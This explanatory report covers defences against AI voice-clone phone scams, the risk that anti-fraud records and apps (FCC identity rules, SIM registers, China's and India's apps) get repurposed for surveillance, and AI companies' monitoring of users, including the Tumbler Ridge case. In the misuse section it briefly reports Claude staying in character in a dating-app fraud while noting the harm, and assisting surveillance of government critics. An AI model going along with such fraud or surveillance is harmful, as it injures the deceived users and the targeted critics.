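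Neither country's method requires anyone to listen to calls. Britain's seems better for a country where most spoofed calls come from overseas and many networks are old. France's makes more sense once nearly every network can carry signatures. Signatures from one country are not automatically valid in another, so international scam calls can still get through. STI-GA spent much of 2025 preparing to let companies in Canada automatically check American signatures, and it vets any foreign authority that wants to connect its system to the American one.

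### Two phones that check each other

A phone can also check a call without relying on the phone companies. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes fake call detection, a feature Google began to release in June 2026. When a daughter calls her mother, the daughter's phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation to her mother's phone. If a scammer fakes the daughter's number, no confirmation arrives. The mother's phone then checks with the daughter's phone whether it is making a call. If the reply is no, the mother's phone warns her to hang up.

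This is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. A cloned voice, however good, cannot change the response from the daughter's phone. The mother doesn't have to judge anything, and neither phone analyzes what the caller says. If the call to Brightwell displayed her daughter's number, as WFLA reported, the feature might well have exposed the call as fake.

The warning depends on a reply from the daughter's phone, so a scammer could try to call while it is off or out of range. Both people also need Google's phone, contacts and messaging apps on a fairly recent Android phone, so a mother with an iPhone isn't protected even if her daughter has Android. If 60% of people had the required phone and apps, and relatives chose their phones independently, only 36% of pairs (0.6²) would be protected. The true share would probably be higher, because families often buy the same brand. Lynch and colleagues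 give no figures for misses or false alarms.

The feature depends on Google, which switched it on by default and can change or withdraw it. Google built it on Rich Communication Services (RCS), an open messaging standard, so other companies could add the same check to their phone apps. That would protect more people and make them less dependent on Google. Encryption hides the content of the confirmation, but whoever runs the messaging servers may still see that the two phones were in contact. That reveals much less than a recording of the call, and the phone companies already know the call took place.

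### A signal inside the voice

CallShield, an experimental system from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, verifies callers without the internet or help from phone companies (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, *CALLSHIELD*, 2026). It hides the check in the sound of the call, so it could work on the old networks that remove signatures. Two people first share a secret key, for example when they meet. During a call, software makes tiny changes to the caller's speech that listeners barely notice. These changes encode one bit in each 40-millisecond slice of speech, or 25 bits per second.

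The mother's phone sends a challenge over this channel. The daughter's phone calculates a response from the challenge and the secret key, then sends it back. The mother's phone does the same calculation and compares the results. Someone without the key cannot produce the right response, and a recording of an earlier call doesn't help because the challenge is different each time.

A phone line damages some of the bits. In clean conditions the receiving software read 98% of them correctly, but at that rate only about two-thirds of 20-bit messages would arrive without an error. CallShield therefore adds error-correcting bits and resends messages that fail. Genuine callers then passed more than 99% of the time on clean audio and over 95% with common distortions, while no attacker without the key passed.

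The check takes 63 seconds on average, which is a long time in a scam that opens with a sobbing "daughter" and quickly moves on to a "lawyer". It also fails on some genuine calls. If the daughter calls 200 times a year and 0.8% to 5% of checks fail, her mother will see about two to ten failures a year. She might never receive a cloned call, so nearly every failure will be a false alarm. A failed check should therefore only prompt her to check another way, though a successful one is good evidence that the call comes from her daughter's phone.

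Two phones can share a key fairly easily. This is much harder for a bank, because each of its millions of customers would have to set up a key with it beforehand. If the daughter really has lost her phone and borrows a stranger's, she has no key to prove who she is.

### Passwords and calling back

A family password works on the same principle as CallShield, but people memorize the secret, so it works even on a borrowed phone. However, the daughter has to say the password aloud, and a scammer who overhears it or tricks her into revealing it can use it later. CallShield never sends its key. Asking about something only the daughter would know avoids reusing the same password, but her social media posts may contain the answer.

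Calling back is probably the best check that most people already have. A scammer can easily display a false number on an outgoing call, but diverting a call made to the real number is much harder. If Brightwell had called her daughter, the daughter could have answered and ended the scam, no matter which phone the scammers had used. Google's feature automates much the same check by checking what the real phone is doing.

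Calling back can fail if the daughter is asleep or at work, or if scammers have infected the mother's phone, as in the Seoul case. A frightened parent also has to remember to call back, as with the password. There are no good figures on how often people manage this during a real scam, so it would be unwise to treat the advice as a substitute for every technical defense.

### What a verified caller can still do

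All the automatic checks start from a claim about who is calling. When a scammer fakes the daughter's number, the scammer makes that claim through the number, and a phone can check it. But in FOX 13's account of the Brightwell case, the caller used a different phone, so the number on the screen could have been genuine and might have received an A. The caller made the false claim only in the conversation, so a phone had no way to determine whose identity to check unless software listened to the call or Brightwell requested a check.

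A correct A-level attestation could even help the scammer. Many phones show a check mark or the word "verified" next to such a call, and a worried parent may think this means the caller is honest. The FCC (2025) warned that authentication often does not let people know who is calling. It proposed that phone companies show customers an A-level attestation only together with the caller's verified name.

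A caller with a verified name can still lie. In an investment scam, the costliest kind in the FBI's AI-related complaints, the criminal may be a stranger who never pretends to be a relative. He can use his own number, or pay someone else to register one, and spend months winning the victim's trust.

Verification can still make such a scammer easier to find. The signature leads investigators to the company that signed the call, so they can start from a complaint instead of searching everyone's calls. But a scammer who is found may go unpunished. The Congressional Research Service notes that people behind illegal robocalls rarely pay their fines, and that the government collected none of the penalties it imposed in 2023. A scammer working from another country under a false name is even less likely to be punished.

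So verification cannot fully replace listening, but it could greatly reduce how much listening is necessary. In the earlier example, a detector checked a million calls, 100 of them with cloned voices, and only 0.6% of its alarms were correct. If phones could verify that 900,000 of those calls came from the real phones of people in the recipient's contacts, the detector could skip them. All 100 cloned calls would be among the other 100,000, unless a scammer had got hold of a contact's phone. The detector would still catch 95 of the cloned calls but would raise about 1,500 false alarms instead of 15,000, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Most alarms would still be wrong, so they should still trigger only warnings. The larger benefit is that nine calls in ten, including most conversations between friends and relatives, would need no listening.

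## Whether anti-fraud records and apps get put to other uses

Call signing can show that a caller has the right to a number without revealing who the caller is. The FCC is also considering whether phone companies should identify every customer and keep the records for years. Those records could help investigators trace a reporter's source as easily as a scammer. Repurposing means using data collected or powers granted for one aim, such as stopping fraud, for another. How often it happens is hard to establish because governments often announce how much fraud they have stopped but seldom publish who else has searched the records.

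### The FCC's plan to identify phone customers

The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a notice adopted for public comment on April 30, asks whether phone companies should have to collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued ID number and another phone number from every new or renewing customer. Companies might also have to check copies of identity documents. They would keep everything until four years after the customer leaves, which is how long the government has to bring some robocall cases. Customers who make large numbers of calls would also have to explain what the calls are for.

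Phone companies must already know their customers, but the rules do not specify how. The FCC thinks some companies do far too little, and it expects identity checks to deter some scammers and make the rest easier to find. It proposes a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call that a careless company lets through. At that rate, the 3,978 fake Biden calls that Lingo Telecom gave an A, the top caller-ID rating, would have cost it about $9.9 million, compared with the $1 million it agreed to pay.

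The FCC's model is banking, where the rules have gained new purposes. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to fight money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it added identity checks for new accounts to cut off money for terrorists, and banks must now check customers against government lists of suspects. The FCC asks whether phone companies should do the same.

The FCC already raises other uses in its proposal, asking whether the records could help police investigate drug and human trafficking, espionage and "influence operations". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers this proof that the real aim is to abolish anonymous phones. The proposal shows that the FCC regards general police use as a benefit, but not that its concern about robocalls is a pretext. The agency has plenty of complaints about robocalls to justify that concern.

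Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026) predicts that the plan would help immigration agents and other domestic surveillance. This is an inference, since the FCC has announced no such purpose. But federal law already lets investigators obtain a phone customer's name and address with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. If every phone company held a verified name and address for every number, investigators could learn much more from the same subpoena.

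The FCC had not announced a final customer-identity rule by early December 2026. It adopted other robocall rules in November, which Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes as new certifications for internet phone companies that want direct access to US numbers. Those rules do not require ordinary customers to show identification.

### Would it catch scammers?

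*Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) urges the FCC to drop the plan. The two groups argue that many illegal robocalls come from abroad, and that ordinary customers lack the means and the desire to make thousands of calls. They would prefer that every phone company sign its calls, which they say would "drastically reduce" unwanted ones. That prediction is too optimistic, because many spoofed calls already carry an A-level attestation.

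Two other privacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, discuss the FCC's largest robocall case in *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). The groups write that the operators used shell companies, aliases and short-lived phone providers to make more than five billion calls in three months. They think the operators' documents would probably have passed the proposed checks.

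The size of that operation also suggests that checks would do the most good where phone lines are sold in bulk. Five billion calls in 90 days is about 56 million a day. If one ordinary phone line could make 500 calls a day, the operators would have needed over 110,000 lines. A company selling that capacity can question a customer who wants 10,000 lines without requiring ID from ordinary customers. CDT and EPIC would accept stricter checks for high-volume callers, people who buy numbers in bulk and foreign-based customers. The FCC has asked whether to use such tiers.

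The privacy groups don't mention, though, that tiers would do little about the scam against Sharon Brightwell. People who stage a family emergency need only one phone, so identity checks would have to cover ordinary customers to reach them. Even then, the checks would work only if the scammers used an American phone account and their own names. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned in a 2024 alert that criminals were using AI-generated images to get fake identity documents past banks, and a shop that sells prepaid phones is unlikely to be better than a bank at spotting the fakes.

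### Who could lose a phone

Much of the harm would fall on people who can't produce the documents. EFF and the ACLU cite research that about 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government photo ID, even an expired one. CDT and EPIC cite a different analysis, in which over 7 million have no valid one. How many would lose service depends on what identification the FCC accepts. A bank can identify an American by a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number, which almost every citizen has. If phone companies could do the same, lacking a photo ID would matter much less, though undocumented immigrants would still have trouble.

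The demand for a second phone number is harder to defend, because someone buying a first phone has no other number to give. The FCC also asks whether to reject P.O. boxes and mail-forwarding addresses. Scammers often use these addresses to hide, but so do people hiding from a violent partner. The National Network to End Domestic Violence told the FCC that behavior the agency treats as suspicious is often a safety measure for survivors, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. CDT and EPIC quote the network as saying that for survivors, "access to a phone is often access to safety itself".

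Substitute addresses could partly solve the address problem. Many states give them to survivors, and a Treasury ruling lets US banks use the state agency's address for customers in these programs. The FCC could adopt the same rule, but it would not help a woman who has just left home and has not yet applied to a program, or one whose husband keeps her documents.

Phone companies would also have a reason to turn honest people away. Suppose a company earns $60 a year from a customer, and a scammer who gets through its checks makes 1,000 illegal calls. The base fine would be $2.5 million. If the company expected to pay it every time, it would lose money, on average, on applicants with more than about a 1-in-42,000 chance of being such a scammer. An honest applicant with odd paperwork could easily look riskier than that.

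ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, warns of this kind of overcaution and wants to keep the existing flexible rule. It argues that blocked calls and damaged reputations already give phone companies good reason to keep scammers out. This is true of most companies, but hard to believe of the small group of carriers behind most of the illegal calls that ZipDX analyzed. The phone industry's trade groups have raised similar objections to the plan, and they have a financial interest because their members would pay for the checks.

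### What happened to data the phone companies already had

The best American evidence on repurposing comes from location data. Phone companies have to know roughly where a phone is to connect its calls. CDT and EPIC write that all four major US wireless companies sold access to this information without their customers' consent, and that it reached bounty hunters and bail bondsmen. EFF and the ACLU say a private buyer could locate someone in real time for as little as $300. In 2024 the FCC fined the companies nearly $200 million, and they fought the fines in court.

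AT&T cut back most of its sales of phone location data in 2018 but kept some that it said protected customers, including services for roadside assistance and fraud prevention. It announced an end to all of them in January 2019, after a journalist paid a bounty hunter to find a phone. Fraud prevention can therefore be one reason a data market stays open. The police did not run this market, and buyers did not need a subpoena.

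Thieves also repurpose records. Hackers who broke into T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people. In 2024, AT&T disclosed the theft of call and text records for nearly all its wireless customers. The same year, investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had entered American phone networks in the attack known as Salt Typhoon. EFF notes that the hackers reached phone companies' systems for police wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service was thus able to use systems that Congress had required for American investigators.

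These cases show that phone companies have struggled to protect the records they hold, but not what share of a new identity register would leak. The FCC's plan would spread the records among thousands of companies instead of putting them in one national database. That limits the damage from any single theft, but it leaves many small companies guarding documents that even the largest ones have failed to protect. A leaked address is also harder to change than a stolen password, since few people can move to escape someone who has found where they live.

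### What SIM registration did in other countries

Many countries already require people to identify themselves before using a SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to its network. Their experience should be the best guide to the FCC's plan, but researchers have done little to measure it.

Critics usually cite GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies. Its *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) reported no evidence that registration reduces crime, and its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) repeated the finding. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* relies on the 2016 version, as does much of the later commentary, often in nearly the same words. The apparent agreement among many sources comes mostly from one statement by an industry that has to pay for registration. GSMA reported only a lack of evidence, and nobody has shown that registration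 fails to reduce crime.

A fair test of SIM card registration would compare countries that introduced it with similar ones that did not. For example, monthly phone scams might rise from 10,000 to 12,000 after a country starts registering SIM cards. If scams rose by 50% over the same period in neighboring countries without registration, the country might have had 15,000 without the law, so registration may have prevented 3,000 a month. Researchers can't tell from a before-and-after count alone whether registration reduced scams, and most of the published evidence consists of such counts or of anecdotes.

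The anecdotes do explain how criminals get around the rule:

- In Pakistan, according to Privacy International, registration led to a black market in unregistered SIM cards and a rise in identity fraud.
- In Kenya, prisoners were still using unregistered or wrongly registered cards to steal millions of shillings five years after the government began enforcing its law, as ENACT (2020), a research program on organized crime in Africa, reported.
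- In the Philippines, investigators told senators in September 2023 that they had registered a SIM card using an ID with a picture of a monkey.

The Philippine government promoted its registration law as a way to stop text scams. The Daily Tribune (2026), a Manila newspaper, wrote that even strict registration tends to push fraud onto other platforms, and listed borrowed IDs, overseas call centers and encrypted messaging apps among the ways around it. Some fraud almost certainly moves, but how much moves and how much disappears is still unknown.

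When a register works poorly, officials often respond by collecting more data. Pakistan began requiring fingerprints from SIM owners in 2015, after the Taliban's massacre at a school in Peshawar. *Crime*, an article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, mentions a news report that the Taliban had used a woman's SIM card. In India, Gangwar, Mantri and colleagues worked with the Telangana state police to examine weaknesses in identity checks for SIM cards. Their paper, *Telecom SIM Subscription Fraud*, recommends moving from document checks to "predictive, analytics-enabled identity verification". This may well catch more false registrations, but it would also turn a list of names into a system that scores everyone who wants a phone.

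Registers have leaked as well. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including national ID numbers. The communications ministry denied that the data had come from its systems. Mexico created a national register in 2009, and Mexican newspapers soon reported that its contents were for sale. Congress repealed the law three years later, after seeing no improvement in the fight against crime. In 2022 the country's Supreme Court struck down a successor that would have required fingerprints or other biometric data. Mexico began a new registration drive, without biometrics, in January 2026.

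The registers are partly meant for police use, so the harder question is whether police use them against people who are not criminals. One example comes from China, which has required real names for phone numbers since 2010. After protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, a protester in Beijing told CNN that a police officer had phoned because the protester's mobile signal had been recorded near the demonstration. Police can trace a signal to a person only if somebody has linked the phone to a name. According to The Citizen, registration also makes it much simpler to intercept communications.

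### China's anti-fraud app

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, released the National Anti-Fraud Center app in March 2021. The app warns users about suspicious calls, texts and software, and lets them report scams to the police. Users register with a phone number and can verify their identity with an ID number and a face scan. To screen for scams, the Android version needs access to sensitive parts of the phone, such as call records and text messages.

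The app was on more than 200 million phones by September 2021, according to the Financial Times. Installation was officially voluntary, but people in many places complained that local officials, schools or employers had made them install it. Some local governments also gave their staff sign-up targets. Officials with targets to meet, such as police officers, have little reason to tell people they can refuse.

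The Financial Times reported that police were using the anti-fraud app to identify and question people who had looked at foreign financial news sites. A user in Shanghai said the police got in touch after the user visited an American financial news service, and asked about contacts abroad.

The report relies on the accounts of people whom police contacted, and it does not establish how the police learned about the visits or why they called. An ordinary iPhone app cannot read the pages a user opens in another app, but Chinese phone companies can see which sites their customers connect to, so the police may have had the information from the network, with or without the app. Many Chinese fraud victims lose money on fake foreign investment sites, so a crude filter could have mistaken a real financial site for a scam, but that would not explain why an officer needed to know about a person's foreign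 contacts.

Chinese officials and state media deny that the app monitors private communications and say it collects what it needs to warn users about fraud. The denials are hard to evaluate because no independent body in China can inspect the ministry's servers and publish what it finds.

Human Rights Watch has reported that Tibetans have had to install the app, in a region where police search phones and detain people for contacting relatives abroad. Turquoise Roof, a research group that studies Tibet, examined the Android version in 2024 and raised similar concerns about how much of a phone it could access. These accounts are fairly good evidence that installation was compulsory, but it is a further inference that data from the app led to particular arrests, since police can also find a forbidden photograph by searching a phone by hand.

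The benefits are just as hard to isolate. Chinese police have published very large totals for scam calls blocked and payments stopped, and said that reported phone and online fraud began to fall in mid-2021, a few months after the app appeared. But they had started a nationwide campaign in October 2020 against people who sell SIM cards and bank accounts to scammers, and had made hundreds of thousands of arrests. Banks and phone companies were also blocking more scams. The app may have contributed, but nobody outside the ministry can say how much without figures that compare its users with similar people who did not install it.

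The evidence is much clearer in another Chinese case, in which officials used a disease-control system against people trying to recover their savings. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their money in a suspected fraud at several rural banks planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. Many found that their Covid health codes, which determined whether they could travel or enter buildings, had turned red although they had no known exposure. The city authorities later admitted that officials had changed the codes of 1,317 depositors without authority. Five officials were punished, which shows that even Beijing considered the case embarrassing. It became public because so many depositors compared their phones, whereas an official who secretly read one depositor's messages would have been much harder to catch.

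### India's five-day order

India came close to making an anti-fraud app compulsory for a much larger market. Its Department of Telecommunications runs Sanchar Saathi, an app that lets people report suspected scam calls, block a stolen phone and check whether anyone has registered a SIM card in their name. On November 28, 2025, the department ordered phone makers to install the app on all new phones within 90 days and to send it by software update to phones already on their way to shops. The department also required that users not be able to disable or restrict the app's functions.

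The government had sent the order to companies privately, and the public learned of it when Reuters reported it on December 1. Opposition politicians and privacy groups called it a tool for snooping. Reuters also reported that Apple did not intend to comply. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, then said that anyone could delete the app, which was hard to reconcile with the text of the order. On December 3 the government withdrew the requirement, saying that the app was becoming popular enough without it, with 14 million downloads and 600,000 people signing up in a single day.

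Nobody had shown that Sanchar Saathi spied on its users, and it had helped people recover hundreds of thousands of lost phones. Critics objected to what a later government or update could do with software that nobody could remove. They succeeded quickly, without a court ruling, because ordinary people could understand the order, a large company was willing to refuse it, and the app was not yet on most phones.

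Some of the celebrations overstated the victory, because the withdrawal did not cover a second order issued the same day as the first. Under that order, WhatsApp, Signal and similar services would work only while the SIM card used to register the account was in the phone. Since buyers in India have to identify themselves to get a SIM card, the order ties a messaging account more closely to a verified person. It attracted less attention, perhaps because it doesn't add a new app to people's phones.

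### What makes repurposing likely

The cases differ in four ways that seem to matter: whether people can refuse, where the records are kept, who controls them, and whether anyone can stop misuse.

| Case | Can people refuse? | Who holds the records? | Who could stop a misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal | Only by giving up phone service | Thousands of phone companies | Courts, Congress, the FCC |
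| Mexico's 2009 register | Only by giving up phone service | The government | Congress, which repealed it |
| China's anti-fraud app | Officially yes, but often not in practice | The police ministry | Mainly the ministry and the Communist Party |
| Sanchar Saathi | Yes, once the government withdrew its order | The telecommunications department | Courts, Parliament, press, phone makers |

Central storage probably matters most, because an official or a thief can search records already stored in one place without help from the people the records describe. ICLE writes that data a company never collected, or has deleted, "cannot be stolen or misused".

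People can delete a voluntary app when they hear that someone has abused it, and the risk of losing users gives the operator a reason to behave. Making the app compulsory removes that risk and prevents the people with most to fear from the app from opting out.

When the police control anti-fraud records and apps, a fraud warning can lead more directly to an interrogation. A bank or phone company can at least insist on a subpoena, and sometimes fights one in court. But bounty hunters have obtained location data from private companies, so keeping records away from the police is not enough to protect the data.

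Where courts are weak, a single misuse can become routine. Mexico's Supreme Court was able to strike down a biometric register before it did any harm, but a Tibetan whom police order to install an app has no comparable court to turn to. Even strong courts can't stop misuse they don't know about. The American companies sold location data for years before a journalist made the practice widely known.

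Four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, especially since the features tend to occur together. A government with weak courts is also more likely to make an app compulsory and let the police run it.

### Would a determined government build it anyway?

A government that wants to monitor people doesn't need an anti-fraud app to do it. China had a real-name phone system and extensive internet monitoring long before 2021. In Xinjiang, police made residents install a different app that searched their phones for forbidden files, and it wasn't presented as a way to stop phone scams. Tibetans would still face phone searches if the anti-fraud app were withdrawn.

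Such systems are also quick to build. The Philippines registered about 114 million SIM cards in roughly seven months. If the lack of a register were the only obstacle, a democracy that refused to create one today would delay a future authoritarian by less than a year.

This objection is strong when a government has already decided on surveillance and nobody can stop it. It is weaker when a government wants more surveillance but has to win votes, pass budgets and persuade companies to cooperate. India's government gave up compulsory installation within a week when it met resistance. If the app had already been on every phone, the government could have added a new function in an update, and opponents would have had to notice it before they could object. Fighting fraud also wins support that open surveillance would not, because millions of people will install software that promises to protect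 their parents' savings but few would install it to help the police find protesters.

Also, a government that starts a register after taking power learns only who has a phone from then on. If it inherits the FCC's files, it learns who bought which number years earlier, when the buyers had no reason to be careful. A civil servant who gets a second phone in 2027 to call a reporter, and cancels it the following year, would still be in her phone company's records in 2031, whoever was president by then.

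## When AI companies watch their own users

An AI company has the words its customers typed, which might be a medical worry, a draft resignation letter or a plan for a fraud. This is more revealing than a phone company's record of whom a customer called and for how long. The AI company uses software to scan nearly everything its users write, to find the few who are planning a crime.

### From a prompt to a ban

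OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT:

1. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that would help someone carry out violence.
2. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include text classifiers, blocklists, and software that compares files with known illegal material.
3. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior.
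4. The staff dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. A ban can cover the user's other accounts too.
5. If the investigators see an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

Banned users can appeal, but OpenAI itself decides the appeal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process, in which investigators also start from partners' tips and public information.

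AI companies often can't detect misuse by reading one conversation at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. About three in four of the profiles were Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these fake profiles sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who compared accounts could see the fraud. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when a user disclosed a serious illness.

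### What the companies keep

Comparing requests across weeks and accounts requires storing them. The storage periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's documentation for its API (which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software), and Google's privacy notice for Gemini as it stood in 2025.

| Service | What the company keeps | Longest normal period |
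|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Chats the user has deleted | 30 days |
| Claude, consumer plans | Chats that automated systems flag as breaking the rules | 2 years |
| Claude, consumer plans | Safety scores for flagged chats | 7 years |
| Claude, consumer plans | Chats the user allows Anthropic to train on, without identifying details | 5 years |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers and classifier results, for abuse monitoring | 30 days |
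| Google Gemini app | Chats that human reviewers have read | 3 years |

Keeping scores for seven years matters because a classifier can flag text wrongly. If it flags a novelist's murder scene in 2026, the score could stay on file until 2033.

Businesses have negotiated better terms. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic kept for 30 days everything that customers sent to its strongest models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode existing agreements to keep nothing. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic relented in September after talking to more than 100 business customers. It promised a system that would keep the data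 in cloud storage controlled by the customer, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system was ready.

OpenAI had announced something similar two weeks earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's stored requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only what kind of problem the checks found and how serious it is. They do not see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to contest a decision. Suspected images of child abuse are an exception. OpenAI can also withdraw this protection from a customer, with notice, to investigate a severe risk.

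So AI companies can look for misuse across many requests without employees reading them. They built these systems for customers who could take their business elsewhere, and someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce doesn't have that leverage. The Defense Department had more leverage than anyone, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used its version of Claude.

### Clio

Anthropic also analyzes its users' conversations in bulk with a tool called Clio, which its researchers described in December 2024. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users and arranges the rest in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on about 20,000 artificial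 conversations whose topics the researchers already knew.

Some of the first results revealed mistakes by Anthropic's own classifiers. They had flagged job seekers asking for help with a résumé, apparently because a résumé contains personal information. They had also flagged ordinary programming questions about network security and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. These are among the few wrongful flags that an AI company has publicly documented. Anthropic found them by looking at groups of conversations for which its classifiers gave conflicting results.

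Since February 2025, Anthropic has used Clio for the Economic Index, a series of reports on which jobs people use Claude for. No one needs to know who the users are for these reports. Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse, including a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. To investigate misuse, investigators do need to know which accounts are in a group, so the privacy protection then depends on who has permission to look.

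### What the monitoring has caught

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

Anthropic stopped a group it links to Russian espionage that had targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had stolen the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also banned suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

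OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an apparent scam network in Cambodia, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company says the operation it stopped seems to have reached few people. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had tried Gemini, mostly to speed up work they could already do.

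This record suggests that the monitoring does some good, but nobody outside the companies can tell how well it works. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are the most notable ones, not typical ones. The published cases don't show how many frauds the classifiers missed, how many innocent users lost an account, or how long an operation had been running before anyone noticed. In several cases the harm had already happened. A ban also may not last. The operator of one platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of being banned.

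The companies have an interest in appearing vigilant, and Anthropic has an interest in accusing Chinese competitors, which it does in a good part of its September report. But the report also admits embarrassing failures. In one Chinese case, Claude went along with work on monitoring critics of the government over many sessions. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four research groups examine its safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), and they might eventually supply some of the missing figures.

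### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself, DW reported. OpenAI's scanning systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

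The Tumbler Ridge shooter had described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. They decided that the chats did not meet the company's threshold of an "imminent and credible risk" (ARY News, *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*, 2026). OpenAI banned her account and did not contact the police. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police published her name (CFJC Today, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

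By February 26, OpenAI was saying that changes it had since made to its rules would have led it to send the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). The policy it published in April still refers to imminent and credible risk, but allows staff to report someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town that month. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient". He wants a national threshold for reporting such cases, so that companies no longer set their own.

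The courts may be first to set a standard for when AI companies must warn about a threat. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on September 21. The case centers on a duty to warn. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has ever applied this duty to an AI company and that all the claims are untested. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But unlike a therapist, who has met the patient, OpenAI's reviewers had only text, and much of the violent text people write is fiction.

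OpenAI also controls most of the evidence. The province asked for the chats and did not get them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Some of the conversations became public only because an American journalist revealed them. The federal government said they raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

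To judge whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable, even a court with the full chat history would need to know how many other users wrote similar things around that time and hurt nobody.

### What more reporting would cost

OpenAI told the authorities about possible violence more than 200 times from July through September 2026. It says these referrals have helped disrupt violent plots. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to an arrest, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these numbers.

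OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer in Brazil, and the FBI passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the man, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt. His lawyer says OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the lawyer is right, investigators had to judge the man without seeing the whole conversation.

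A lower threshold would bring in many more people like him, and many who are plainly harmless. Suppose 20,000 users a year write things as alarming as Van Rootselaar did, and five of them would go on to attack someone. Both figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published real ones. If OpenAI reported all of these users, the police would investigate 4,000 people for every attacker. Some would be novelists. Others would have a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that torments them with violent thoughts they have no wish to act on, and a visit from armed officers could seriously harm them. People with such thoughts might also stop asking for help if they heard that users were being reported.

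The best argument for reporting more is that the police can check things OpenAI can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. What they find may clarify an ambiguous message. But reporting more also means that the police would open a file on someone because of what he told a chatbot, and in some countries that file would put him in more danger than he poses to anyone else.

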